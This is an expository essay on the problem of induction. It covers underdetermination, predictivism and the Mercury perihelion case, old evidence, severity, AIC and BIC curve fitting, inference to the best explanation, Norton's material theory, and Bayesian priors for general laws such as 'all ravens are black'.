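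Goodman's own solution was to project the better-entrenched predicate. He favoured "green" over "grue" because people have used "green" in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) argued that this was inadequate. Entrenchment describes which predictions people make, but speakers who had always used "blite" would have as good a record with it as we have with "black", since it has been true of every raven they have examined. Under Goodman's rule, they should then expect future ravens to be white.

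Laudan noted that Goodman's argument supports only the weaker claim that some rivals survive the evidence, not the stronger claim that all of them do. Seeing a thousand black ravens doesn't help a naturalist choose between "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are blite", but it does refute "all ravens are red". Laudan also objected that two laws with the same instances need not be equally well supported, and this holds on most accounts of evidence. A Bayesian would cite the prior, and others would cite simplicity or success in predicting something surprising, for example, all of which go beyond the observations themselves.

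### Temporary and permanent underdetermination

The raven laws make conflicting predictions, so a single raven newly examined after 2061 could refute at least one of them. This underdetermination is temporary, or "transient", because new evidence could end it. Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence could end it.

In most of the well-known historical cases, the evidence fit rival theories only temporarily. Before anyone discovered the bacterium that causes cholera, some physicians thought the disease was contagious, while others thought people got it by inhaling decomposing matter. *Underdetermination in Science* cites Dana Tulodziecki's argument that the data available at the time were not enough to show which view was right. The positions of the planets in the sky supported Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy equally well. Then, in 1610,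 Galileo used a telescope to observe the phases of Venus, which contradicted Ptolemy's arrangement.

Underdetermination is permanent only if the rival theories are empirically equivalent, meaning they have exactly the same observable consequences. Bas van Fraassen gave an example in 1980. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws predict the same observations if it is moving at any constant velocity. Each velocity gives a different theory, so Newton's theory has infinitely many rivals, and any observation that refuted one of them would also refute his.

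Kyle Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argued that the few convincing examples of this sort do not support sweeping conclusions. In the Newtonian case, we can easily avoid the problem by taking no position on how fast the universe as a whole is moving. Someone who was wrong about its velocity would still be right about almost everything else in the theory.

John Earman offered two more serious examples from physics. The first compares Newton's theory, in which gravity is a force, with a version in which space-time is curved and there is no gravitational force. John Norton has replied that these are one theory written in two ways. The second example, which is harder to dismiss, is that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart.

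Other philosophers have tried to show that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival by giving a recipe for producing one. In André Kukla's recipe, the rival to any theory T is that the world obeys T whenever someone is observing it and different laws the rest of the time. Such rivals are easy to construct, and Kyle Stanford compares them to Descartes's evil demon, who might be deceiving us about everything. Any doubt they raise applies equally to the belief that there is a table in the next room, so they do not show that scientific theories are especially doubtful. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in 1993 that such rivals are parasitic, because they take all their predictions from the theory they are supposed to compete with.

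Two years earlier, Laudan and Leplin had argued that nobody is entitled to call two theories permanently equivalent. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) outlines their three premises: what counts as observable changes as scientists develop new instruments, theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, and scientists add and abandon those assumptions as they learn more. Two theories that have the same observable consequences today may therefore have different ones later. Even van Fraassen's example looked testable for a time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a stationary ether, and on that assumption, optical experiments should have revealed absolute motion. The experiments detected none, and physicists eventually gave up the ether.

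The usual reply compares whole systems, each made up of a theory and all its auxiliary assumptions. If two complete systems have the same observable consequences, no assumptions remain outside them that could change. A second reply is that scientists face the problem as long as a theory has some equivalent rival, even a different one each time, whenever they have to decide whether to believe it. Both replies assume that such rivals usually exist, but the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher and others therefore say they will worry about a rival once someone produces it.

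Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can favor one of two theories even if the two are permanently equivalent. Suppose only one of them follows from a broader theory. Evidence for a different consequence of the broader theory supports the broader theory, and so, they argued, it also supports the theory that follows from it. Support often passes from a broad theory to its consequences in this way, but not always, because it depends on the probabilities involved. In Carnap's chess tournament, the news that a woman had won supported a claim but counted against something the claim entailed.

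### Rivals nobody has thought of

A theory's rivals may include some that nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill warned that two hypotheses might both account for the known facts, and that there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are not equipped to conceive. Duhem similarly argued that even if Foucault's experiment had refuted the particle theory of light for good, it would not have proved the wave theory, because light might be something else. In the twentieth century, physicists did conclude that neither theory was adequate and that light has properties of both waves and particles.

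Kyle Stanford built a general argument on cases like this. He says that temporary underdetermination is enough for the argument, even without empirically equivalent rivals, provided that it keeps recurring, so that whenever scientists accept a theory there is probably some fundamentally different one that the existing evidence supports about as well. He concedes that today's best theories are much better supported than any rival now on offer, but he uses the history of science to argue that there are rivals nobody has thought of yet. In mechanics, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to modern physics. Each time, according to Stanford, the evidence that had seemed to support the old theory supported its successor as well, although nobody had yet conceived of the successor. He finds the same pattern in nineteenth-century theories of inheritance and in other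 fields, and infers that today's theories probably have such unconceived rivals too.

This weakens Kitcher's answer. If scientists have repeatedly failed to think of well-supported rivals, their failure to produce one today is weak evidence that none exists. Bayesians group such rivals under the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that the theory under test is false, and it is very hard to say how probable the evidence would be if that claim were true.

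Critics doubt that the historical record supports so general a conclusion. Each case takes detailed research to establish, and *Underdetermination in Science* questions whether there will ever be enough cases, particularly outside physics. It also notes that later evidence has settled many of the best-known ones, and asks why we should expect new ones to replace them. Stanford accepts that the historical evidence is fallible. His argument is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and present-day science may differ from earlier science in relevant ways, such as having far more data and far more people looking for alternatives.

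Van Fraassen held that we can make full use of a theory by believing only what it implies about observable things, and not its account of what lies behind them, so for him an unconceived rival with the same observable consequences would do no harm. But Stanford's rivals differ in their observable consequences, and critics of van Fraassen point out that a theory's predictions about future observations also go beyond the evidence. How much the difference between rivals matters depends on what is being predicted. Newton's and Einstein's theories give almost the same positions for most of the planets, so astronomers could predict next year's positions very accurately without knowing about relativity. Near a black hole the two theories disagree enormously, and Newton's followers could have found little sign of this in the planetary records they had collected.

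## How rivals are ruled out or ranked

The northern winter is about six days shorter than the summer, so the sun seems to move faster in winter. Greek astronomers believed that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles, and they could reconcile this with the seasons in two ways. They could place the Earth away from the centre of the sun's circle, or keep it at the centre and have the sun travel round a small circle whose own centre moves along the large one. Around 200 BC Apollonius of Perge showed that the two arrangements fit the observations equally well. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, argues that scientists' choices between such theories reveal what they value besides agreement with the observations. This leaves open whether those values lead scientists to true theories or only to theories they like.

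### Predicting the evidence in advance

Whewell thought that when a theory correctly predicts something surprising, luck cannot explain the success, so the theory must be true. Mill replied that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". The dispute continues over predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theorist built the theory to fit it. Bayes' theorem gives predictivists no obvious help, because the likelihood P(E|H) is the same whether someone proposed H before or after observing E.

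Patrick Maher's 1988 thought experiment (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018) suggests why it seems to matter whether a theory came before its evidence. One person watches 99 coin tosses that follow no visible pattern, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory and have the same evidence, but most of us would trust only the second about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who initially thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the second person had a reliable method should now be almost certain of it.

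The advance prediction is evidence about the forecaster's method, and it is evidence about the coin only through that method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. In that case, someone who only watched the tosses is about as believable as someone who predicted them, because anybody can see the pattern.

Most predictivists therefore hold a weak version of the view, in which successful prediction is a symptom of some other merit. Peter Lipton suggests that this merit is freedom from fudging. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, proposed that it had negative weight. A theorist who already knows the data is under pressure to make such repairs and may not notice how bad they are, while one who predicts the data has no opportunity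 to make them. But a critic who can already see that negative weight is a poor idea learns nothing more about its merit from knowing when it was proposed.

Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", and Colin Howson supported him with an argument about priors. Suppose two general theories each have a prior of 0.2. The first entails the observation. The second has an adjustable constant with ten equally probable values, only one of which entails the observation, so the version with that value has a prior of 0.02. After the observation, the first theory is ten times as probable as that version of the second, whether the theories were proposed before or after the observation was made.

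Historians have not found that scientists consistently give extra credit for prediction. Stephen Brush argued that physicists assessing general relativity gave the bending of starlight no extra credit for having been predicted, but that chemists did give Mendeleev extra credit for predicting unknown elements. Eric Scerri and John Worrall dispute his account of the chemists. According to *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013), scholars have re-examined the famous cases many times and still dispute whether the scientists involved treated novel predictions as special.

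### Use-novelty and the orbit of Mercury

In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a version of predictivism in which it doesn't matter when the evidence was discovered. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if it was already well known. His example was the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, which was 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity adds a shift of 43.

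The example simplifies the history. *The Origins of General Relativity*, from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, quotes a 1907 letter in which Einstein wrote that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion with a relativistic theory of gravity. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe about 50 pages of calculations, most of them from June 1913, in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of the theory. Their first answer, 1,821 arcseconds, was far too large because they had made the sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. With the mass corrected, the draft gave 18. Einstein kept quiet about this result and worked on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think he was right to do so, since a real prediction of 1,800 would have refuted the draft, but 18 was only a disappointment. The Einstein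 Papers Project lists the failure among three flaws that eventually made him lose confidence in the draft and start afresh.

Einstein aimed to explain Mercury's orbit from the beginning, and it helped him eliminate an earlier theory. If "use" includes any influence on the theorist, the orbit was not use-novel. Zahar's claim is more plausible if "use" means setting a value to match the data. The equations of 1915 contained no constant that Einstein could adjust to get 43 arcseconds per century. If the result had been 30, he could only have accepted it or changed the theory again. Discarding theories until one fits the evidence is also a way of using that evidence, but Einstein went through very few, and a few tries would probably not come within five arcseconds of the right answer by luck.

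Worrall has developed this narrower reading, on which the question is whether a theorist *needed* the evidence to arrive at the theory. The wave theory of light, for instance, leaves open the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the light and dark fringes that appear when the light passes through two slits. Those fringes support "light is a wave, and sodium light has this wavelength" only if there is already independent reason to think that light is a wave. The bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow follows from the wave theory itself, so it supports the theory without that independent reason. Critics of use-novelty often object that a theorist's private hopes and intentions can't affect how well the evidence supports a theory. Worrall's version answers this objection because it makes support depend on the logical relation between the theory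 and the evidence, with biography only a clue to that relation.

Ronald Giere took the idea to its extreme, arguing that evidence used to build a theory cannot support it at all because that evidence had no chance of refuting the theory. Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, finds that 300 are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this conclusion very well, even though it was derived from them, because we already have good reason to believe that the urn has a fixed proportion of black tickets and that each draw is independent of the rest.

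### The problem of old evidence

Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians have trouble counting Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity at all. Astronomers had been sure of the anomaly (E) for decades, so for Einstein in 1915 P(E) was 1. If P(E) is 1, then P(E|H) is 1 as well, and Bayes' theorem becomes

P(H|E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

If the evidence is already certain, it does not change the probability of the theory. Even if P(E) is 0.99, the evidence can multiply the probability of the theory by at most 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%. Yet physicists regard Mercury's orbit as one of the best early pieces of evidence for the theory.

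Howson replied in 1984 that we should use the probabilities of somebody who did not know E. Suppose such a person thinks that, if general relativity is false, the extra advance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds. The measured range of 40 to 50 then has a probability of 1/10 if the theory is false and 1 if it is true, so the observation multiplies the odds on general relativity by 10. It is hard to decide what else this imaginary person doesn't know. Physicists who had never heard of the anomaly might have had more faith in Newton's theory, and we can't remove one belief and leave all the others unchanged.

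Daniel Garber's 1983 reply starts from what Einstein learned in November 1915, that his theory *entails* an advance of 43 arcseconds. Standard Bayesian theory can't represent this discovery because it treats people as if they already knew every logical consequence of their beliefs. Garber relaxed that assumption, so that learning that a hypothesis H entails evidence E can raise the probability of H even if E was already known. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson revised the approach in 2015, replacing the discovery of entailment with the discovery that the theory adequately explains the evidence.

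Garber's reply fits what happened to Einstein, who later said that the result gave him heart palpitations. It works less well for a student who hears about the theory and its success with Mercury in the same lecture, and so never believed one without the other, because Mercury's orbit is evidence for that student too. Howson's reply covers the student, but it relies on the imaginary ignorance. The two replies probably answer different questions, Howson's being how strongly the orbit supports the theory and Garber's being why Einstein's confidence jumped when it did.

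### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges support by how severely the evidence has tested a hypothesis. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and probably would not have fit if the hypothesis were false. Surprising predictions tend to make severe tests, which would explain their appeal, but Mayo's criterion does not require novelty. When a teacher calculates the average of a class's exam scores, the claim about the average comes entirely from the data. It has still passed about as severe a test as possible, because a false average would not have matched the scores.

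Mayo's second example is the 1919 eclipse, when British astronomers checked Einstein's prediction that the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results, from Brazil and from the island of Principe, agreed with the prediction. Another set from Brazil did not, and the astronomers discarded it, saying that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo argues that this was legitimate, though it resembles the kind of rescue Popper warned against, because the astronomers had evidence about the mirror itself. Robert Hudson has questioned how good that evidence was, and Mayo answers that the set was in any case too suspect to use.

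The criterion is most useful for explaining why hunting through data for correlations is dangerous. One study that Mayo discusses compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and reported several high correlations. If researchers examine 100 unrelated pairs and accept any correlation that chance would produce only 5% of the time, they should expect about five false discoveries. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober object that Mayo has changed the definition here. In the exam score example, she asked whether *this* hypothesis would fit the data if it were false, but now she asks whether the procedure would have found *some* correlation even if none were real. Mayo maintains that both questions express the same idea.

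A hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be improbable. If a patient tests positive for the disease that one person in a thousand has, the claim "this patient has the disease" passes a fairly severe test, yet most people who test positive are healthy. Howson has used cases like this to argue against Mayo. She replies that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim and is not meant to measure the claim's probability. Her reply is consistent, but a doctor deciding on treatment also needs the probability.

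Severity also has limits with broad theories. The eclipse results would have been unlikely if starlight bent by only half the 1.75 arcseconds that general relativity predicts, which is the Newtonian figure. They would not have been unlikely if some other theory of gravity also implied 1.75 arcseconds. Mayo accepts this, and says the eclipse severely tested a claim about the deflection of light, not the whole of general relativity. Similarly, no black raven has severely tested "all ravens are black" against "all ravens are blite", since both laws predicted it.

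### Simplicity and the curve-fitting problem

"All ravens are black" seems simpler than "all ravens are blite", at least to people who grew up with the word "black". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* surveys ways philosophers have tried to measure simplicity, including by the form of a theory's sentences, by how easily observations could refute it, and by how briefly someone can write it down. The clearest results concern curves, where simplicity can mean having few adjustable coefficients.

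Suppose a scientist has ten measurements with some random error in each. The best-fitting straight line, y = a + bx, has a total squared error of 12. The best quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², has a total squared error of 11. This small improvement is little evidence for the quadratic, because the best quadratic can never fit worse than the best line (setting c to zero gives the line). A polynomial with ten coefficients would pass through every point, but it would fit the random errors too, which statisticians call overfitting.

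Two widely used scores charge a curve for its coefficients. Hirotugu Akaike published the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in 1973 and Gideon Schwarz the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978. With n data points, k coefficients and a total squared error of RSS, they are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

and lower is better. For the line, n ln(RSS/n) is 10 × ln 1.2, or 1.82. For the quadratic it is 10 × ln 1.1, or 0.95.

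| | Squared error | Coefficients | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 12 | 2 | 5.82 | 6.43 |
| Quadratic | 11 | 3 | 6.95 | 7.86 |

Both scores prefer the line. The quadratic would have had to bring the squared error below about 9.8 to win on AIC, and below about 9.5 to win on BIC. (The formulas are approximations that assume many more data points than coefficients. With ten points, the usual correction to AIC favours the line further, and for a curve through every point the formulas break down, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

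AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict new measurements from the same source. Coefficients chosen to fit ten particular points also fit the errors in those points, so the curve fits them better than it will fit new data. Akaike showed that each coefficient inflates the apparent fit by the same amount on average, and the 2k term corrects for this.

BIC approximates how probable the data are under each family of curves, averaged over the values the coefficients could have. The quadratic family includes many more curves than the linear one, and most of them fit badly, which lowers its average. The ratio of two such averages is a Bayes factor. Here the difference of 1.43 in BIC corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2 in favour of the linear family, which is weak evidence. Someone who thought the two families equally probable beforehand would now give the linear one a probability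 of about 67%.

AIC and BIC estimate different things, so they can disagree, especially in large samples, where BIC's penalty for each coefficient is much larger than AIC's. Forster (2002) finds in *The new science of simplicity* that neither is best in all conditions. BIC does better when an extra coefficient brings the curve hardly any closer to the truth, and AIC does better when the gain in closeness outweighs the extra sensitivity to random error.

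Neither score justifies a forecast far outside the data. If the ten points lie at x = 1, 2, ..., 10, the fall in squared error from 12 to 11 implies a quadratic coefficient of about 0.044, positive or negative. Between x = 1 and x = 10, the line and the quadratic are never more than about 0.5 apart, which is less than the typical error in a single measurement. At x = 20 they are about 9 apart, and at x = 100 about 390. The line's better AIC score applies to predicting new points in the range already sampled, where the choice hardly matters. The BIC calculation gave the quadratic a probability of one third, and it covered only two families of curve, neither of which allows for a process that changes after x = 10.

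#### Why prefer the simpler theory?

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result in 1994 to defend simplicity without assuming that nature is simple. They argued that families of curves with fewer coefficients are less prone to overfitting and so tend to predict better, other things being equal. Even a false simple model can predict more accurately than a true complicated one if there are too few data to estimate all the true model's coefficients accurately.

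Hitchcock and Sober later applied this to predictivism. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can inspect both theories and calculate their AIC scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. If we can't, her success is a sign that she did not overfit, which gives us a reason to trust her theory more.

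This defence covers less than the word "simplicity" suggests. The curve y = a sin(bx) has two coefficients, the same as a line, but for almost any ten points, some large value of b makes it pass close to all of them. Akaike's theorem excludes such families, so counting coefficients is not a general measure of flexibility. The method also cannot rank "all ravens are black" against "all ravens are blite", because neither law has an adjustable coefficient and both fit the evidence perfectly, so they receive the same score.

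Kevin Kelly defended a preference for simple theories on behalf of people who seek the true theory, and not only accurate predictions. He argued that no method can show at any given moment that the simpler theory is true, but that starting with simple theories is the most efficient route to the truth. Suppose the true curve is a polynomial of unknown degree. If it has some curvature, enough data will reveal it, but no amount of data can rule out a curvature too slight to have shown up yet. A scientist who starts with the line and adds a term only when the data demand it changes theory at most once for each term. A scientist who starts with the quadratic has to switch to the line if no curvature appears, or risk being wrong forever, and then switch back if a slight curvature appears later.

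The same reasoning can favour "all ravens are black" over "all ravens are blite". Suppose the candidates are "all ravens are black" and, for every future year, the law that ravens first examined after that year are white. Anyone who starts with "all ravens are black" changes their mind at most once, whereas someone who starts with the 2061 law may have to switch to "all ravens are black" in 2062 and then give that up when white ravens appear in 2090. But this result depends on the list of candidates. If the candidates were "all ravens are blite" and, for each year, a law that ravens first examined after that year are not blite, efficiency would favour starting with "all ravens are blite". Like the rest of formal learning theory, Kelly's argument also gives no probability for the colour of the next raven.

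### Inference to the best explanation

Doctors, detectives and scientists often accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain what they have found. Gilbert Harman named this "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would provide the most understanding, and argued that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He drew this distinction because if "best" meant only "most probable", people would have to know which explanation was most probable before they could use the method.

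Copernicus's astronomy explains why planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards. We watch them from a moving Earth, and they appear to reverse when Earth overtakes them or they overtake Earth. Ptolemy's followers could reproduce the reversals, but only by giving each planet an extra circle and adjusting the circle's size and speed to fit the observations.

One reason to think lovely explanations are true comes from the success of science. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that this success would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least roughly true. Later defenders restrict the argument to successes that theorists did not build in, because it is no surprise that a theory fits facts it was made to fit. Critics reply that some false theories also made impressive new predictions. Their examples include Ptolemy's astronomy, assumptions that Adams and Le Verrier used to locate Neptune,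 and parts of Kepler's 1596 book explaining the spacing of the planets. Some realists answer that the parts of an old theory that produced its successes usually survive in its successor, and that we should believe only those parts. This advice is sensible in hindsight but harder to apply to a current theory, because nobody knows which of its parts will survive.

Bas van Fraassen raised a more basic difficulty: the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot, as Vulcan was for Mercury's orbit. Defenders usually require the best explanation also to be good enough in its own right. Van Fraassen also argued that people who give a theory extra probability for its explanatory merit, beyond what Bayes' theorem allows, can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees an overall loss. Many defenders now don't add this extra probability, and say that asking what would explain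 the evidence is how people without exact numbers arrive at reasonable priors and likelihoods.

### Norton's material theory of induction

A biologist would probably choose between black and blite ravens by looking at pigment. Ravens are black because of how their feathers develop, and nothing in that process depends on whether anyone has examined the bird by 2061. This argument relies on facts about birds, not on a general preference for simple or explanatory theories. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, holds that all good inductive reasoning relies on local facts in this way. In his view, no rule of induction applies everywhere, and the strength of an inference depends on the facts that justify it.

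In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2025) discusses Marie Curie's conclusion that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of the single sample she had prepared. Generalising from one case is normally a mistake, but Curie could do it because chemists of the previous century had discovered that samples of a given crystalline substance share their crystal form. Inferring the melting point of all wax from one lump would be poor reasoning, since "wax" covers many different mixtures. Probabilistic inferences also need supporting facts. Researchers can generalise from a survey to a population if they picked people at random, but without some such fact their calculations don't support the generalisation.

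For ravens, the facts support a weaker claim than the law that all ravens are black. Biologists know of mutations in many species that stop feathers from forming pigment, so they can expect nearly all ravens to be black but should not be surprised by a white one. For the ten data points, the choice of curve depends on what the scientist measured. If x is the stretch of a spring, physics supports a straight line up to a limit and gives reasons to distrust it beyond that. Norton similarly argues that we expect the climate to keep warming because of what climate scientists have found out about the causes of warming, not because of a principle that trends persist.

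*The Facts of the Matter (2022)* objects that theories of induction mainly disagree about the proper aims and standards of inference, which no fact about the subject matter can settle. For example, AIC is used to find the model that will predict most accurately and BIC to find the most probable model, but facts about the spring don't determine which of these a scientist wants.

The most common objection to Norton's theory is that it leads to a regress. Curie's inference needed a general fact about crystals. Chemists learned that fact by induction, and that induction needed further facts that someone also had to learn by induction. If each fact must be more general than the one it supports, the chain either never ends or ends in something like the uniformity of nature, which brings back Hume's problem.

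Norton argues that facts support one another rather than forming such a ladder. For example, archaeologists check dates from historical records against radiocarbon dating, and scientists calibrate radiocarbon dating with objects dated from historical records. He compares a mature science to an arch, in which the stones on each side hold up the other. Just as builders put up an arch on temporary scaffolding, scientists begin with hypotheses that they must later support independently. Ptolemaic astronomers calculated the distances of the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them fit tightly inside one another, but never found independent support for this. Copernicus's hypothesis also yielded distances, and Newton's mechanics later supported it.

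This replaces the regress with circles of support, which critics have questioned. Julien Tricard argues that a claim can lend support only if it already has some, which is impossible if support runs in a circle. He also argues that no finite stock of local facts can support laws of unlimited scope without some further general principle. Norton answers that scientists can provisionally adopt a hypothesis of unlimited scope in place of Tricard's principle, and justify it later when other parts of the science come to support it. In a 2026 exchange, Raphael Scholl asked for more assurance that the circles are harmless. Norton replied that nobody could check a whole science alone, but that any scientist who found an unsupported piece would become famous, so the long stability of mature sciences is strong evidence that there are none.

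That reply is persuasive about the pieces but less so about the whole, because a science's long stability is a fact about the past. A second biology could agree with ours on everything anyone has examined so far, but differ on how pigments, genes and the instruments for studying them all behave in whatever nobody examines by 2061. Its claims would support one another as ours do. Norton argues that such rivalries are unstable, since the first piece of evidence to favour one side strengthens its further inferences and weakens its competitor's. But no observation made before 2061 could favour either of these two biologies.

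## Whether a general law can become probable

If a law starts with a probability of zero, no observation can raise that probability. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by P(E|H)/P(E), and zero times any number is still zero. Someone who gave "all ravens are black" a prior of zero would still be certain it was false after seeing a million black ravens. The Bayesian proof that enough black ravens make the law nearly certain therefore needs a prior above zero. But priors that seem impartial often give general laws a probability of zero, or very close to it.

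### The rule of succession

Suppose there are N ravens in the world and a naturalist has no idea how many are black. The naturalist might treat every number from 0 to N as equally probable. There are N + 1 of these numbers, so the law that all N ravens are black has a prior of 1/(N + 1). The naturalist then examines n ravens picked at random. Since every make-up of the population was equally probable, so is every make-up of the sample, and the probability that all n are black is 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' theorem,

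P(all N are black | n are black) = [1/(N + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

The same prior gives a probability for the next raven. The probability that n + 1 ravens in a row are black is 1/(n + 2), and dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives

P(the next is black | n are black) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The formula for the next raven is the rule of succession, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace's work in the 1770s. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) applies the formula for the law to a population of 1,000,000 ravens, of which 1,000 have been examined and all 1,000 were black. The probability that every raven in the population is black is then 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.001, while the probability that the next raven is black is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999.

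The two figures are consistent. If each of the remaining 999,000 ravens has a 1 in 1,002 chance of not being black, the naturalist should expect about 997 exceptions, and it would be surprising if there were none. The observations supported the law strongly, multiplying its probability by 1,001, but it is still improbable because it started at about one in a million. Rathmanner and Hutter nevertheless think the result contradicts common sense and normal scientific practice, because the naturalist has to be almost certain that some ravens are not black after seeing a thousand that were.

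Laplace's example was the sunrise. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, so the sun had risen 1,826,213 times and the rule gave a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it would not rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who knew why the sun rises should be far more confident, but many critics ignored this. One complained that by the same reasoning a child of 10 has an 11/12 chance of living another year and a man of 80 has an 81/82 chance. The rule assumes that every trial is alike and that we know nothing else relevant, and neither assumption holds for human lifespans.

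In 1847 Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, saw the difficulty with laws. If 100 instances have all been favourable and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being favourable. He thought the mathematics was right, and that people are more confident than these odds imply because they also believe, from long experience, that nature follows uniform laws.

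### Carnap's retreat to the next instance

If the population is infinite, (n + 1)/(N + 1) becomes zero, however many black ravens anyone has seen. Carnap's systems have the same feature. In 1952 he described a whole range of inductive methods, which differ in a number λ (lambda). With two colours treated alike, if s of the first n ravens were black, the probability that the next one is black is

(s + λ/2)/(n + λ)

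A larger λ makes the method slower to learn from experience, and λ = 2 gives the rule of succession. Under that rule, the probability that the first raven is black is 1/2. As long as every raven so far has been black, the probability for the next rises to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The probability that all of the first n are black is the product of these fractions, 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. Each raven is more likely to be black than the one before, but the chance of an exception falls too slowly to keep the product from approaching zero. Howson (2000) notes in *Hume's Problem* that universal laws get zero probability for every λ above zero.

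Carnap accepted this and argued that we can manage without probable laws. An engineer who uses a law of physics to build a bridge needs it to hold for that bridge, and perhaps for a few hundred others, but not for every case in an infinite universe. He therefore proposed judging a law by the probability that its next instance will conform to it, which can be close to 1 even when the law itself has probability zero.

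Carnap's retreat from laws to their next instances works for an engineer with a few bridges to build. After 1,000 black ravens, the rule of succession gives a 99% chance that the next ten are all black. But the chance that the next 1,001 are all black is only 1/2, so it doesn't justify the confidence scientists have in a law when they apply it millions of times.

We can also weaken the law by replacing "all" with "nearly all". With the uniform prior and an infinite population, after we observe 1,000 ravens, all black, the probability that at least 99% of ravens are black is 0.99996. Rathmanner and Hutter call such claims "soft hypotheses". They object that we would still have to say something about the exact law, and that giving it probability zero means being certain that it has exceptions. For ravens, the soft hypothesis is probably the better claim, since biologists expect an occasional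 white one. But a soft hypothesis is a poor substitute for a law of physics that is supposed to have no exceptions.

### Giving laws a positive prior

The obvious solution is to give the law itself a positive prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces this idea to three articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. Infinitely many laws can each have a positive prior if the priors shrink fast enough. For example, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Jeffreys gave simpler laws higher priors and proposed measuring an equation's simplicity by how few adjustable parameters it had.

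In 1932 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how evidence can make a general law probable, and Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) reconstruct his calculation in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. The law that all ravens are black gets a prior of 1/2, and the other half is spread evenly over all the possible proportions of black ravens. The probability of seeing n black ravens in a row is 1 if the law is true and 1/(n + 1) if it is false. Seeing them therefore increases the odds on the law by a factor of n + 1 and raises its probability from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace's rule gives the same number for the probability that the next raven is black, but here it is the probability that every raven is black.

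The prior can be much lower than 1/2 and still have a large effect. If it is 0.01, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A thousand black ravens multiply them by 1,001, which makes them about 10 to 1 in favour of the law. The table shows the result for four different priors, each with the uniform alternative:

| Prior probability of the law | Probability after 1,000 black ravens | Chance that the next raven is not black |
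|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

People with any of these priors would agree that the next raven will almost certainly be black, but they could disagree completely about the law.

The result also depends on what we expect if the law is false. The factor of 1,001 comes from an alternative on which half the ravens might easily be some other colour. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula that covers alternatives closer to the law. If, under the alternative, we expect about one exception in a thousand ravens, the same 1,000 observations only double the law's odds, and a prior probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.02.

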